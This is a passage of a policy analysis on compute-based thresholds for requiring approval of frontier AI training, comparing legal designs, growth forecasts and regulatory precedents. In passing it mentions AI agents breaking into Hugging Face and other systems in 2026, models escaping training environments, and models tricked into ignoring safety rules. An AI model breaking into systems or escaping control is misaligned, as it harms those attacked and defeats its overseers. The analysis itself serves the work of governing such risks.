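In the steel case, the European Court of Justice let lawmakers regulate some industries first, provided that they reviewed the choice at reasonable intervals. For AI, a reasonable interval is short. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI used about 5×10^26 operations to train Grok 4. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the largest run two years later will be 25 times that size.

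An outdated coverage rule keeps covering developers who no longer pose the risk lawmakers had in mind and misses developers who now do. California's SB 53, which sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, could do both. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that better computing technology and continued investment could push more models over the threshold, bringing in more developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that more efficient methods could produce more capable and riskier models below it. DeepSeek's latest models were still below the threshold in October 2025, but the federal testing body CAISI found them far easier to hijack, or to trick into ignoring their safety rules, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

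Prior approval stops being useful when anyone can already download an equally capable model, or when defenders have fixed the weaknesses that such a model could exploit. Newer models overtake a leading model within a few months, but this does not make the older model safer, and either of those changes may take much longer.

Lists of companies and places become outdated too. A developer may stop frontier training but remain on the list, while a company founded by its former staff is missing from it.

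### Six ways to update coverage

| Device | How coverage changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number with scheduled review | Lawmakers set a threshold and reconsider it on set dates | They may be slow or change nothing |
| Threshold tied to the largest run so far | The number moves automatically, for example to one tenth of the largest run | Somebody has to know how large that run was |
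| Adjustment by an agency | Officials change the number under powers in the law | They may favour a company or fail to act |
| Reviewed list | Officials add and remove named developers or places | Each decision takes evidence and time |
| Expiry date | The rule lapses unless lawmakers renew it | They may renew an outdated rule or let a useful one lapse |
| Routes into and out of coverage | A developer enters or leaves because of evidence about it | Entry may come too late and exit too early |

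Reviewing the rule every two years would be too slow, because at fivefold growth a year the largest training run becomes ten times larger in about 17 months. Legislating adds to the delay. If Californian officials recommended a new threshold in January 2027 and the legislature adopted it that autumn, it would normally take effect in January 2028, by which time the largest run could have grown fivefold.

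An expiry date usually lets a rule run for years before it must be renewed. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would end its federal testing programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to BillTrack50. Even if the compute used in the largest training run only doubled each year, it would grow 128-fold in that time. Congress would have to decide whether to keep the programme when it expired, but the threshold would need updating long before then. Congress could also renew the programme without updating the threshold, just as it renewed the voting-rights formula with decades-old data.

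Letting an authority add developers case by case can extend coverage to those that a numerical threshold misses. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. To require approval before training, the authority would need to know about a run before it starts. A law could therefore require developers to give notice of all runs above a lower threshold, such as 5×10^24 operations, and let the authority require approval for those that raise concern.

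### How many models would a threshold cover?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models would exceed various thresholds. The table gives its median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three rows are running totals at the end of each year, while the last counts only models released that year.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
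|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The forecast starts from the total computing power available for AI. One earlier analysis projected that this would grow 3.4-fold a year, while training compute in Epoch AI's database had grown 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective, and got growth of about 4.1-fold a year.

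They then assumed that training released models would take 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Serving customers, running experiments and other work would take the rest.

To turn this amount into a number of models, they assumed that developers would keep dividing compute between large and small runs as they had from 2017 to 2023. In the middle case, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest take about 90% of training compute, and those trained with between a hundredth and a tenth of the largest model's compute take about 9%. The largest run takes between 5% and 50%. The intervals come from running the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

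This method largely explains why the count in the last row is so steady. Suppose the largest run takes 20% of a year's training compute, and the other runs within a factor of ten of it take 70% in total, averaging 6% each. There are then about 12 other runs, or about 13 including the largest. If every run becomes ten times bigger, the shares don't change, so there are still about 13. The steady count therefore follows from the assumption that developers will keep dividing compute in the same way, and is not separate evidence that they will.

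Comparing 81 models with 15 also overstates the difference between the thresholds, because the first number is a cumulative total and the second covers one year. The median totals for 10^26 imply about 7 new models in 2025, 17 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. In 2028, the fixed threshold would cover a little over twice as many new models as the relative one. The yearly number would matter most to an authority that approves training, because it determines how many applications arrive. Even the relative threshold could bring 7 to 35 applications in 2028, so an authority staffed for 15 might be badly understaffed.

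Kumar and Manning checked their method against data from 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their intervals. In 2021, however, 19 models were within a factor of ten of the largest, about double the median estimate of 9. The test is also fairly weak, because they used data from the same years to build the model.

Events since then fit the forecast but are a weak test of it. In April 2025, outside estimates put two public models above 10^26 operations and about 30 above 10^25. In October, the Carnegie Endowment still described only a few models as above 10^26, which suggests a year-end count towards the lower end of the forecast's range of 3 to 11. Epoch AI also concluded that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5, released that August, than for GPT-4.5, so a leading developer's newest model does not always come from its largest training run. These early figures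 are little guide to 2028, for which the forecast is far less certain.

The numbers are also only a rough guide to an authority's workload. They leave out models that developers never release, and they may miss smaller models because Epoch AI's database includes only notable ones. But they include models released only in China, whose developers would not need approval under an American or European law based on sales.

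### The threshold rises while the capability gets cheaper

A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models steady because it rises with the largest run, so older kinds of run stop needing approval. For example, if the largest run is Grok 4's, at an estimated 5×10^26 operations, and the threshold is one tenth of that, runs above 5×10^25 operations need approval. Kumar and Manning cite past growth of four to five times a year. If the largest run grows fivefold each year, after two years it will use 5×10^26 × 5² = 1.25×10^28 operations, and the threshold will be 1.25×10^27.

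Meanwhile, developers find better model designs, training data and methods, so they need less compute to reach the same ability. Suppose the first model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon is trained with 5×10^25 operations. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer can produce that ability two years later with about 5.6×10^24 operations (5×10^25 ÷ 3²). If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the developer needs only about 1.4×10^24.

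| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | How far below the relative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.5×10^25 | $21 million | 81 times |
| Threefold | 5.6×10^24 | $7.7 million | 225 times |
| Sixfold | 1.4×10^24 | $1.9 million | 900 times |

The first training run to produce this ability would have cost about $69 million and needed approval. Two years later, the authority would be examining about as many runs as before, but dozens of companies could afford to reproduce the ability without needing approval.

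A threshold fixed at 5×10^25 operations would also miss those lower-compute runs, but if efficiency improved threefold a year, they would use only nine times less compute than the threshold. To keep covering the same capability, the threshold would have to fall to 5.6×10^24, and the number of applications would rise sharply. The notice requirement at 5×10^24 would just cover the runs if efficiency improved threefold a year, but would miss them if it improved sixfold.

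All these rates are uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of roughly 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold, so sixfold is slightly outside it. But they measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill might fall faster or more slowly.

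Small developers may also benefit less than the average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured improvement depends on scale and progress for small models has been considerably slower. Growth in the largest runs could slow too, as money, chips and electricity run short. If they grew threefold a year, the relative threshold would reach 4.5×10^26 after two years instead of 1.25×10^27. The gap would be smaller, but any increase in the threshold or in efficiency would still widen it.

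Whether a relative threshold makes sense therefore depends on the danger. Like a size test for developers, it suits the danger of a model escaping during training better than a fixed danger such as help with a biological weapon, which is just as deadly when the model that provides it becomes cheap. Kumar and Manning similarly say that the choice depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from closeness to the frontier.

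The rule would also need protection against a single unusually large run. If one company trained a model with 5×10^27 operations, a threshold set at one tenth of the largest run would jump from 5×10^25 to 5×10^26. The start-up planning 1.2×10^26 operations would no longer need approval, although its security had not changed. A law could reduce this effect by basing the threshold on the average of the five largest runs.

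Even without such a jump, steady fivefold growth would raise the threshold above the start-up's planned run in about six and a half months, so the start-up could avoid approval by waiting.

The authority also has to know how large the largest run was. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the comparison at the start of a period, such as three months, and covering every run within a factor of ten of the largest existing model. A developer would then know before starting a run whether it needed approval. But companies often keep their compute secret, and a foreign developer may not have to disclose it. If the authority mistook a largest run of 2×10^26 for one of 5×10^26, it would set the threshold two and a half times too high.

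### What a count of pretraining leaves out

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* describes reports in early 2025 that larger pretraining runs were giving diminishing returns, partly because of a lack of text. It cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of text in the world, while leading models used around 15 trillion.

Developers usually increase model size and training text together. If compute grows fivefold each year, the rule of thumb for training compute implies that they need about 2.2 times as much text each year, so 15 trillion tokens would become 300 trillion in under four years. This is a reason to doubt that pretraining can keep growing at the same rate, although developers can stretch the supply by repeating text or generating more.

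If pretraining stopped growing, a threshold tied to the largest pretraining run would stop rising. More developers would catch up and cross it, so the number of applications would rise rather than stay steady. The leaders could still improve their models through reinforcement learning, but the threshold wouldn't distinguish them from the developers that had caught up.

Which developers need approval can therefore depend on which training stages the law counts. Suppose the threshold is 5×10^25 operations. One developer uses 6×10^25 for pretraining and 1×10^24 for reinforcement learning. Another uses 3×10^25 for pretraining and 4×10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises breaking into computers. If the law counted pretraining alone, only the first developer would need approval. If it counted every stage, both would, because their totals are 6.1×10^25 and 7×10^25 operations.

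SB 53 counts the compute used for later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* doubted that this phrase would capture the real source of a reasoning model's abilities unless regulators stretched its meaning considerably. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines take a broad view of training, but the term does not easily extend to the compute used when somebody runs the finished model.

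A model can often solve harder problems if it writes out more reasoning before it answers. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 400 billion parameters needs 1.6×10^15 operations to write 2,000 tokens and 1.6×10^17 to write 200,000. The longer output takes a hundred times as much computation, but the model's training compute is the same. A developer could therefore get approval for a modest training run and later make the model much more capable by letting it reason for longer.

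Changing the threshold would not solve this. The authority could instead make approval conditional on tests between training stages, in which the model gets as much time and computation as a determined user could give it. That would help only with runs the authority already covers, and the test budget would also need updating as computing became cheaper.

### Who may change the number

| Measure | Who proposes a change | Who decides | When |
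|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Department of Technology | The state legislature | Yearly recommendations from 2027 |
| AI Act | European Commission | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | When technology makes it necessary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The secretary | Yearly |
| S. 2938 | Energy secretary | Congress | When the secretary proposes a rule |

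California leaves the decision to elected legislators. The department's recommendations will address the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that a definition will apply to it, which would be essential for prior approval.

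An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered. The California Assembly's analysis lists removing that power, dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. Removing the power protects developers from a sudden change by one official, but the legislature can ignore every recommendation. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says the law's value will depend partly on whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier". Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect the state's early choices, including which companies to cover, to shape how it manages AI risks for years.

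The AI Act allows a faster change. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, a binding measure that adds to or changes limited parts of a law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object and can extend this by another three. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would cut the median forecast of models covered in 2028 from 165 to 81, but it would also exempt models that might still be dangerous.

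The Commission can change the threshold, but that cannot fix an outdated definition of what the Act covers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* points out that the Act regulates "models", while much of the risk may come from agents and other systems that developers build around them. If a company combined three models, each below the threshold, into one dangerous agent, a lower threshold might cover the models, but regulating the agent itself might require EU lawmakers to amend the Act.

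The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would give one official the most power, because the secretary would make the yearly adjustment that The Standard describes. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need authorisation to develop covered models and approval to deploy them. If so, the adjustment would determine who needed permission to train. Sanders and Casar would also set up a board of independent experts to advise the department, but advice alone would not stop a secretary who wanted to spare an ally.

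S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), separates the technical work from the political decision. The energy secretary could propose a new definition by rule, and Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket. Requiring approval would make a partisan change harder, but a deadlocked Congress could leave the definition at 10^26 operations for years.

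An American law that lets an agency change the threshold must also give the agency a standard to follow. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily add drugs to the list of banned substances, even though making or selling them then became a crime. Congress had set criteria for adding a drug, including an imminent danger to public safety. The Court left open whether powers to define crimes need stricter criteria than other delegated powers. An AI law that carried prison terms should therefore set a clear standard for changing the threshold, such as evidence that smaller training runs can produce specified capabilities.

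Changes to the threshold also need starting dates that account for runs already under way. A developer might begin a run of 9×10^24 operations in November, just below a threshold of 10^25, and the secretary might then lower the threshold to 5×10^24 in January. Without a transition rule, the developer might have to stop partway or commit a crime. The law could apply the threshold in force when a run began, but that would encourage developers to start large runs just before a reduction. Applying the old threshold only to runs that finish within 90 days of the announcement would limit this.

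Setting the threshold too high is harder to undo than setting it too low. If it is too low, some harmless developers wait for approval, and the agency can correct the error the next year. A threshold that is too high may let a developer train a dangerous model, which nobody can recall if it is stolen. The law could therefore let the agency lower the threshold within published limits but leave the power to raise it with the legislature. This arrangement would give the agency a backlog of applications, because the threshold could fall quickly but rise only slowly.

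### A route out for developers with a clean record

A law could also let individual developers out of coverage. The Voting Rights Act's ten clean years would be far too long here, as neither Anthropic nor xAI has existed for ten years. A shorter version might read as follows:

1. A developer may apply for exemption after three years under the approval rule, if the authority has approved at least two of its training runs.
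2. During those years it must not have concealed an incident, reported one late or left the cause unrepaired.
3. In the previous six months, an outside team must have tried to steal its model weights and to break out of its training environment, and failed at both.
4. An exempt developer must give 30 days' notice of each run and admit inspectors without warning.
5. The exemption covers runs up to three times as large as any the authority has approved for that developer, counting all training stages.
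6. The exemption ends after two years. It ends at once if the developer changes owner, moves training to an uninspected site, adopts a substantially new training method or has a serious incident.

Under the size limit, a developer whose training runs grow fivefold a year, the rate at the frontier, would need approval again after about eight months. The exemption would mainly help companies that repeat runs of a familiar size.

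Three years without a disqualifying failure are weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of such a failure each year, and a careless one has a 30% chance. The careful developer has a 73% chance of three clean years (0.9³), but the careless one has a 34% chance (0.7³). If there were equal numbers of each, about a third of those with clean records would be careless. A careless developer's chance of a clean record would fall below 5% only after nine years.

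Concealment makes the record even less informative. If the authority discovers only a fifth of the careless developer's failures, that developer has a 6% chance of visible trouble each year and an 83% chance of a clean record after three years. It would then qualify more often than a careful developer whose failures were all discovered. The outside attack in the third condition is meant to prevent this, but a company that knows roughly when the attack will come can prepare for it.

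The events of 2026 are a harder test of this clause. If it had been in force from early 2023, some leading developers might have qualified for the exemption in the spring of 2026, shortly before their agents' break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere came to light. Their earlier records concerned models that mostly answered questions, so those records were a poor guide to how agents that could work together for days would behave. The sixth condition should have ended the exemption when training methods changed, but developers change their methods constantly, and an exempt developer would have a strong incentive to describe a new method as a small improvement.

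Exemption would also give established developers an advantage. The start-up would bear the roughly $101 million cost of a six-week wait before each of its first two runs, while an exempt rival would pay nothing, even if inspectors found that the start-up had better security. A company with so much to gain would lobby hard for an exemption, and officials who had approved its previous runs might be reluctant to admit that they had missed something.

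Giving developers with a clean record faster approval would be safer than exempting them, because the authority could still refuse a run before training began. It could promise a decision within ten days, instead of six weeks, to any developer whose current security passed inspection and whose plan resembled a run it had already approved. That would cut the cost of idle chips to about $24 million. A newcomer could qualify after one successful run.

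## Approval that depends on the activity, compared

A law can use a developer's record, revenue or address to help decide who has to apply, but it must also say which activity needs approval. Under activity-based coverage, the activity is the only test, so anyone who does it needs approval, whether a large technology company or a university laboratory. Lawmakers could define the activity by how much compute a training run uses, what the model can do, what data it learns from, or how the developer builds it.

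### Four triggers

A compute trigger is the simplest. It might cover any run that takes a model above 10^26 operations.

A capability trigger would apply once a model scores above a set level on a test, such as one of its ability to break into computers. This measures the danger more directly, but the trigger can apply only after pretraining unless the law relies on tests of the developer's previous model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also argues against making evaluations the main threshold, because they can't account for every risk an advanced system might pose.

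Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and Trump later revoked, contained a data trigger, though only for reporting. Its general threshold was 10^26 operations, but it set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequences, the strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins. The word "primarily" left a gap. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, all of them from sequences, would take 1.2×10^23 operations, so its developer would have had to report it. If sequences made up 5% of the text in the earlier run of 9.6×10^25 operations, that run would have used twice as many sequence tokens. Its developer would not have had to report it, because the run was below the general threshold and did not use primarily sequences. A law could instead count the hazardous data itself, such as the genomes of viruses that infect people.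 Developers can sort such data, as the makers of Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, did when they left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants.

A method trigger would require approval for a way of working, most obviously automated AI research, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The line is hard to draw because engineers at most AI companies already use models to write code. A workable version might require approval before a developer lets AI agents change training software or start runs without a person agreeing to each step. Officials could check compliance only by reading the company's logs and permission settings, and a developer could switch methods halfway through an approved run.

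### How well compute predicts danger

Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, but the relationship has weakened. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) attribute this to models that reason at length before answering, training data generated by other models, and frequent updates that make it unclear where one model ends and the next begins. They still consider compute the best measure available before deployment, but they would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, not to track a particular ability. That range is close to Kumar and Manning's median forecast of about 15 models a year trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

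Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, is more critical of training-compute thresholds. Ansari calls the idea that training compute determines capability false at the frontier, because developers can now add so much capability after training. The main threshold regimes place no requirements on the compute used to run a model. But Ansari keeps the threshold as a first screen, so the two studies disagree less than their tone suggests. Training compute can still be a useful guide to which developers are near the frontier, even if it doesn't determine what their models can do.

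Small models have improved quickly too. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) analysed more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Training compute may have fallen by less, because developers often improve small models by training them on more text. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on five times as much text, uses half the compute. Puri acknowledges that some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks.

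Puri also found that ordinary academic and business workloads needed more compute than the harmful uses in the study, which included disinformation and fraud. No compute threshold, however low, could therefore stop those uses without also restricting ordinary work. This is a good reason not to require approval of training as a remedy for fraud. It is less relevant to thefts and escapes at the frontier, which are the main reasons for requiring approval at all.

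Compute also doesn't reflect what a model is for or who will use it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that different kinds of model, such as text and image models, use vastly different amounts of compute. A video generator could exceed a threshold while a far more dangerous biology model stays well below it.

Researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds some who support them if governments design them well, some who would avoid them, and some who would use them only alongside measures more closely tied to the risk. Proposals for international agreements differ even more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which give a number of operations above which they would ban training. These limits range from 10^24 to 10^27. Two of the four proposals would ban a training run of 2×10^26 operations,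 while the other two would allow it under licensing or monitoring.

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. The second condition is weaker, since a threshold gives the authority no information about the runs beneath it. But the threshold only determines who must apply for approval. The authority can then examine the developer's security, data and plans, so the threshold can be a rough measure of danger, though such a measure would be a poor basis for granting or refusing approval.

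### Why compute is the easiest trigger to check

A developer has to reserve thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity well before a large run, which makes the run hard to hide. The company that owns the data centre can confirm how many chips a customer used without seeing the customer's code. Outsiders can't check any trigger other than compute this way. Officials would have to search trillions of tokens to verify a data trigger, and understand how the developer's research teams work to verify a method trigger.

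Erben and colleagues suggest comparing an estimate of training compute based on the hardware with one based on the model's size and training data. Suppose a developer declares the run of 9.6×10^25 operations but books 50,000 chips for 90 days. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could perform about 1.6×10^26 operations, and the authority could ask what the remaining operations are for. They also propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pretraining, which would also be a sensible time to apply for approval.

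*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the European Union and the United States relied on figures that developers reported and had no independent technical way to verify them. An approval law could make access to data-centre records a condition of the permit.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, say it is misguided to ask whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, because one supplements the other. Heim co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent support for compute thresholds. Their point is sound for prior approval, where the two measures become available at different times.

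### Drugs, aircraft, reactors and pathogens

Governments have long required approval for dangerous activities whoever carries them out. Four American examples work in quite different ways.

**Drugs.** Anyone who wants to test a new drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of laboratory and animal studies and a plan for the trial. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the agency puts it on hold. This first step is the same for a university hospital running its own trial as for a multinational company. Selling the drug requires a second approval, which depends mainly on the trial results.

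**Aircraft.** The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design, the factory that builds copies of it, and each finished aircraft. A prototype has to fly before anyone can prove it is safe, so the agency issues experimental certificates for test flights. Powered single-seat aircraft that weigh less than 254 pounds and meet a few other limits need none of these certificates. Weight, like compute, is a crude measure of danger, but anyone can check it before take-off.

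**Reactors.** In the traditional two-step process, a company needs a construction permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it builds the parts of a reactor that matter for safety, and an operating licence before it loads fuel. At the first step there is no reactor to test, so officials examine the site, the preliminary design and the applicant. The construction permit is the closest match to approval before pretraining. Mark and Scher compare the reactor's accident-prevention features to disconnecting AI systems from outside networks and stopping models from getting out. Universities also need permission for their small research reactors, but the commission does not control most of the federal government's own reactors.

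**Pathogens.** A laboratory must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before it may possess listed germs such as the Ebola virus, and its staff must pass a federal security check before they get access. Registration is a form of prior approval because unregistered possession is a crime. The government must review the list at least every two years. Some toxins are exempt below a set quantity, such as 1 milligram for botulinum toxin and 1,000 milligrams for ricin.

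The toxin limits are a useful precedent for AI because they depend on both the kind of hazard and the amount. Similarly, a law could set one compute threshold for general models and a much lower one for models trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses.

### Where the drug model fits AI badly

People who want AI to require approval often propose "an FDA for AI". *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what that would require. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test a product before taking the next step, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may. Testing and the power to refuse approval reinforce each other. A firm tests more thoroughly when approval depends on the results, and has reason to behave well if it will soon need approval for another product.

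The drug system depends on conditions that AI may not meet. The first is that officials can identify the product. A drug is a particular molecule, so thousands of patients can take the same thing. A model changes whenever someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools, so officials have to decide when it has become a different product and whether earlier test results still apply.

Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. They can look for liver damage, for instance, and use large trials to estimate how often it happens. The worst harms from AI may be ones nobody has imagined, let alone assigned a probability. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of models to the stress tests banks underwent before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

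Unapproved AI development is also harder to detect than unapproved medicine sales. Selling an unapproved medicine on a large scale is difficult when doctors prescribe and insurers pay. A developer could train or use a model without telling anyone, although the owner of a large data centre might notice. Even in medicine, supervision is patchy after approval. The paper cites a finding that, after five years, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies promised for drugs approved in 2008.

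A fourth difference strengthens the case for requiring approval for training. A drug that fails its trials usually does no harm once it is shelved, but thieves can copy and use a model that its developer decided not to release. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether large training runs should need approval even if the developer does not plan to deploy the model.

These objections apply more strongly to some gates than to others. Approval before pretraining falls outside their definition because it cannot depend on tests of the product, and security checks at that stage don't require a theory of unknown harms. The testing problem is most serious for a release licence. Deciding what counts as a new model is a problem for every gate after the first.

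Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is impossible. The American drug law of 1906 let officials remove products from the market but gave them no veto over new medicines. Congress introduced review before sale in 1938, and in 1962 it required proof that a medicine worked. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) begins its account of the 1938 change with a liquid medicine that killed more than 100 people in 1937. Learning from accidents is reasonable only if society can recover from them, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe AI risks may not allow recovery.

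### A scheme with gates before and after training

Salvador imagined a Federal AI Administration, modeled mainly on aircraft regulation, that would approve frontier models in stages. A developer would report how much compute it planned to use for pretraining and fine-tuning. Above 10^26 operations, it would need a Training Authorization before starting. The regulator could also require authorization for smaller runs with new features, such as an untested model design.

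The application would have five parts:

1. details of the model, its training data and its intended use
2. a timetable for each stage of training, with the operations it would use
3. forecasts of what the model would be able to do at various points in training
4. safety measures, with a margin in case the model turned out more capable than expected
5. security at the data centres, graded by the kind of attacker they could withstand

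Developers would have a reason to forecast accurately, because one that predicted too much ability would have to pay for security it didn't need, and one that predicted too little could have its run paused. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on the requirements for release and a test for each. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a certificate with conditions on how the developer could deploy it.

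Salvador chose aviation partly for its safety record, noting that only two people had died on American commercial flights since 2010. That figure leaves out the 2018 and 2019 crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people. The FAA had approved the MAX as a modification of an older design, and its officials did not fully understand the new flight-control software that contributed to both crashes. An AI regulator would run the same risk of approving a change it didn't fully understand whenever a developer described a retrained model as a small improvement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that advanced AI lacks the historical data and known ways of failing that are used to calculate risk in aviation.

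Both papers date from August to October 2024, when Executive Order 14110 was in force and, according to Salvador, no model had passed 10^26 operations. Several models have since done so, so the filter would now cover real runs. Mark and Scher examined the legal side in 2025. The United States has adopted neither of Salvador's gates. Salvador suggested that a first version might cover only release and add training later, and the MONITOR Act would take that first step. The nearest equivalent to a Training Authorization is the internal review in OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026.

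### Six runs under three rules

Suppose a country is choosing among three rules. The place rule requires approval for any training on chips in the country's territory. The developer rule requires approval for any training by a company with annual revenue above $500 million. The activity rule requires approval for any training that brings the total computation used to train a model above 10^26 operations, or that further trains a model already above that threshold.

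Six runs are planned:

- A large domestic company will train a model with 4×10^26 operations at home.
- The same company will carry out an identical run on rented chips abroad.
- A start-up with no revenue will use 2×10^26 operations at home.
- The large company will fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters on a billion tokens of customer emails at home, using about 4.8×10^19 operations.
- A university with annual revenue of $400 million will train a biology model on virus genomes at home, using 3×10^25 operations.
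- The large company will use 2×10^25 operations at home for reinforcement learning on a model that took 3×10^26 to pretrain.

We assume that all of these should need approval except the email model. The large runs could produce models worth stealing, reinforcement learning could produce agents that escape, and the biology model could help someone design a virus.

| Run | Place rule | Developer rule | Activity rule |
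|---|---|---|---|
| Large company at home | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Same run abroad | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Start-up | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Small email model | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Rightly left out |
| University biology model | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Reinforcement learning | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The activity rule does best, with one error against two for the place rule and three for the developer rule. These scores depend on which runs are in the list, and this list makes the place rule look better than it is. Taken literally, the place rule covers the biology model only because it covers all training in the places it names, even a student training a program on a laptop to recognise handwriting.

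The developer rule would also have covered the biology model if the university had been richer, but for a reason unrelated to the virus genomes. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $42 million, so a public grant might well pay for it. The funder could require a safety review even if no law did.

The activity rule covers the run abroad because the company is domestic. To cover a foreign company's run abroad, the country would need another link, such as sales.

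Counting the cumulative total covers the reinforcement learning run, which is below the threshold on its own. But once a model is above 10^26 operations, even a minor correction that took 10^20 would need approval, so the law would have to exempt small additions, at least until they reached some total.

The EU's guidelines show how awkward such an exemption can be. They treat later training by the original provider as part of the same model's development. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the model in the example, a third would be 10^26 operations, so another company could do the same reinforcement learning without taking on those duties. If a company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold for the most advanced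 models is instead a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The same work would exceed that threshold, so a company's duties could depend on how much its supplier had disclosed.

### The three rules compared

| | Place rule | Developer rule | Activity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Misses runs abroad and covers trivial ones | Misses start-ups and covers trivial runs | Misses dangerous models that need less compute |
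| Ease of checking | Large clusters are easy to find | Company accounts show revenue, but only after the year ends | Possible from plans and hardware records, if officials can see them |
| Burden | Enormous if taken literally | Constant for a few companies | Falls on large runs, and grows as more cross the threshold |
| Exposure to equal-treatment claims | Highest when a law names states or favours some countries | Low in the United States, higher in the EU | Lowest, though the effects may be uneven |
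| Need for updating | Rises when developers move | Low for the number, but companies cross it every year | High |

Activity rules are the easiest to defend as equal treatment because two developers that do the same thing have the same duty. But CERRE (2025), a European research centre on regulation, objects that the AI Act's compute thresholds depart from the Act's technologically neutral approach. A developer that took this objection to court would probably fail, as Amazon did when it challenged the Digital Services Act's user threshold.

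The threshold has to be updated to keep this accuracy. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it, although experts and governments had urged it to. A revenue limit can stay unchanged for longer without overwhelming the authority, but only because it does not measure what models can do.

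### Which filters to add

Place and developer tests cannot work alone, because a law requiring approval must also say which activity needs it. The Voting Rights Act required certain counties to get approval before changing a voting rule. Air permits depend on both where a plant is and how many tons it would emit. A company-wide licence of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument supports still has to say what the company may not do without one. In practice, lawmakers therefore have to choose which filters or extra triggers to add to a defined activity.

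If a training run needs approval only when it passes 10^26 operations *and* meets a second test, the second test can only remove runs from coverage, whereas joining the two tests with *or* can only add runs.

| Combined rule | Missed | Wrongly caught |
|---|---|---|
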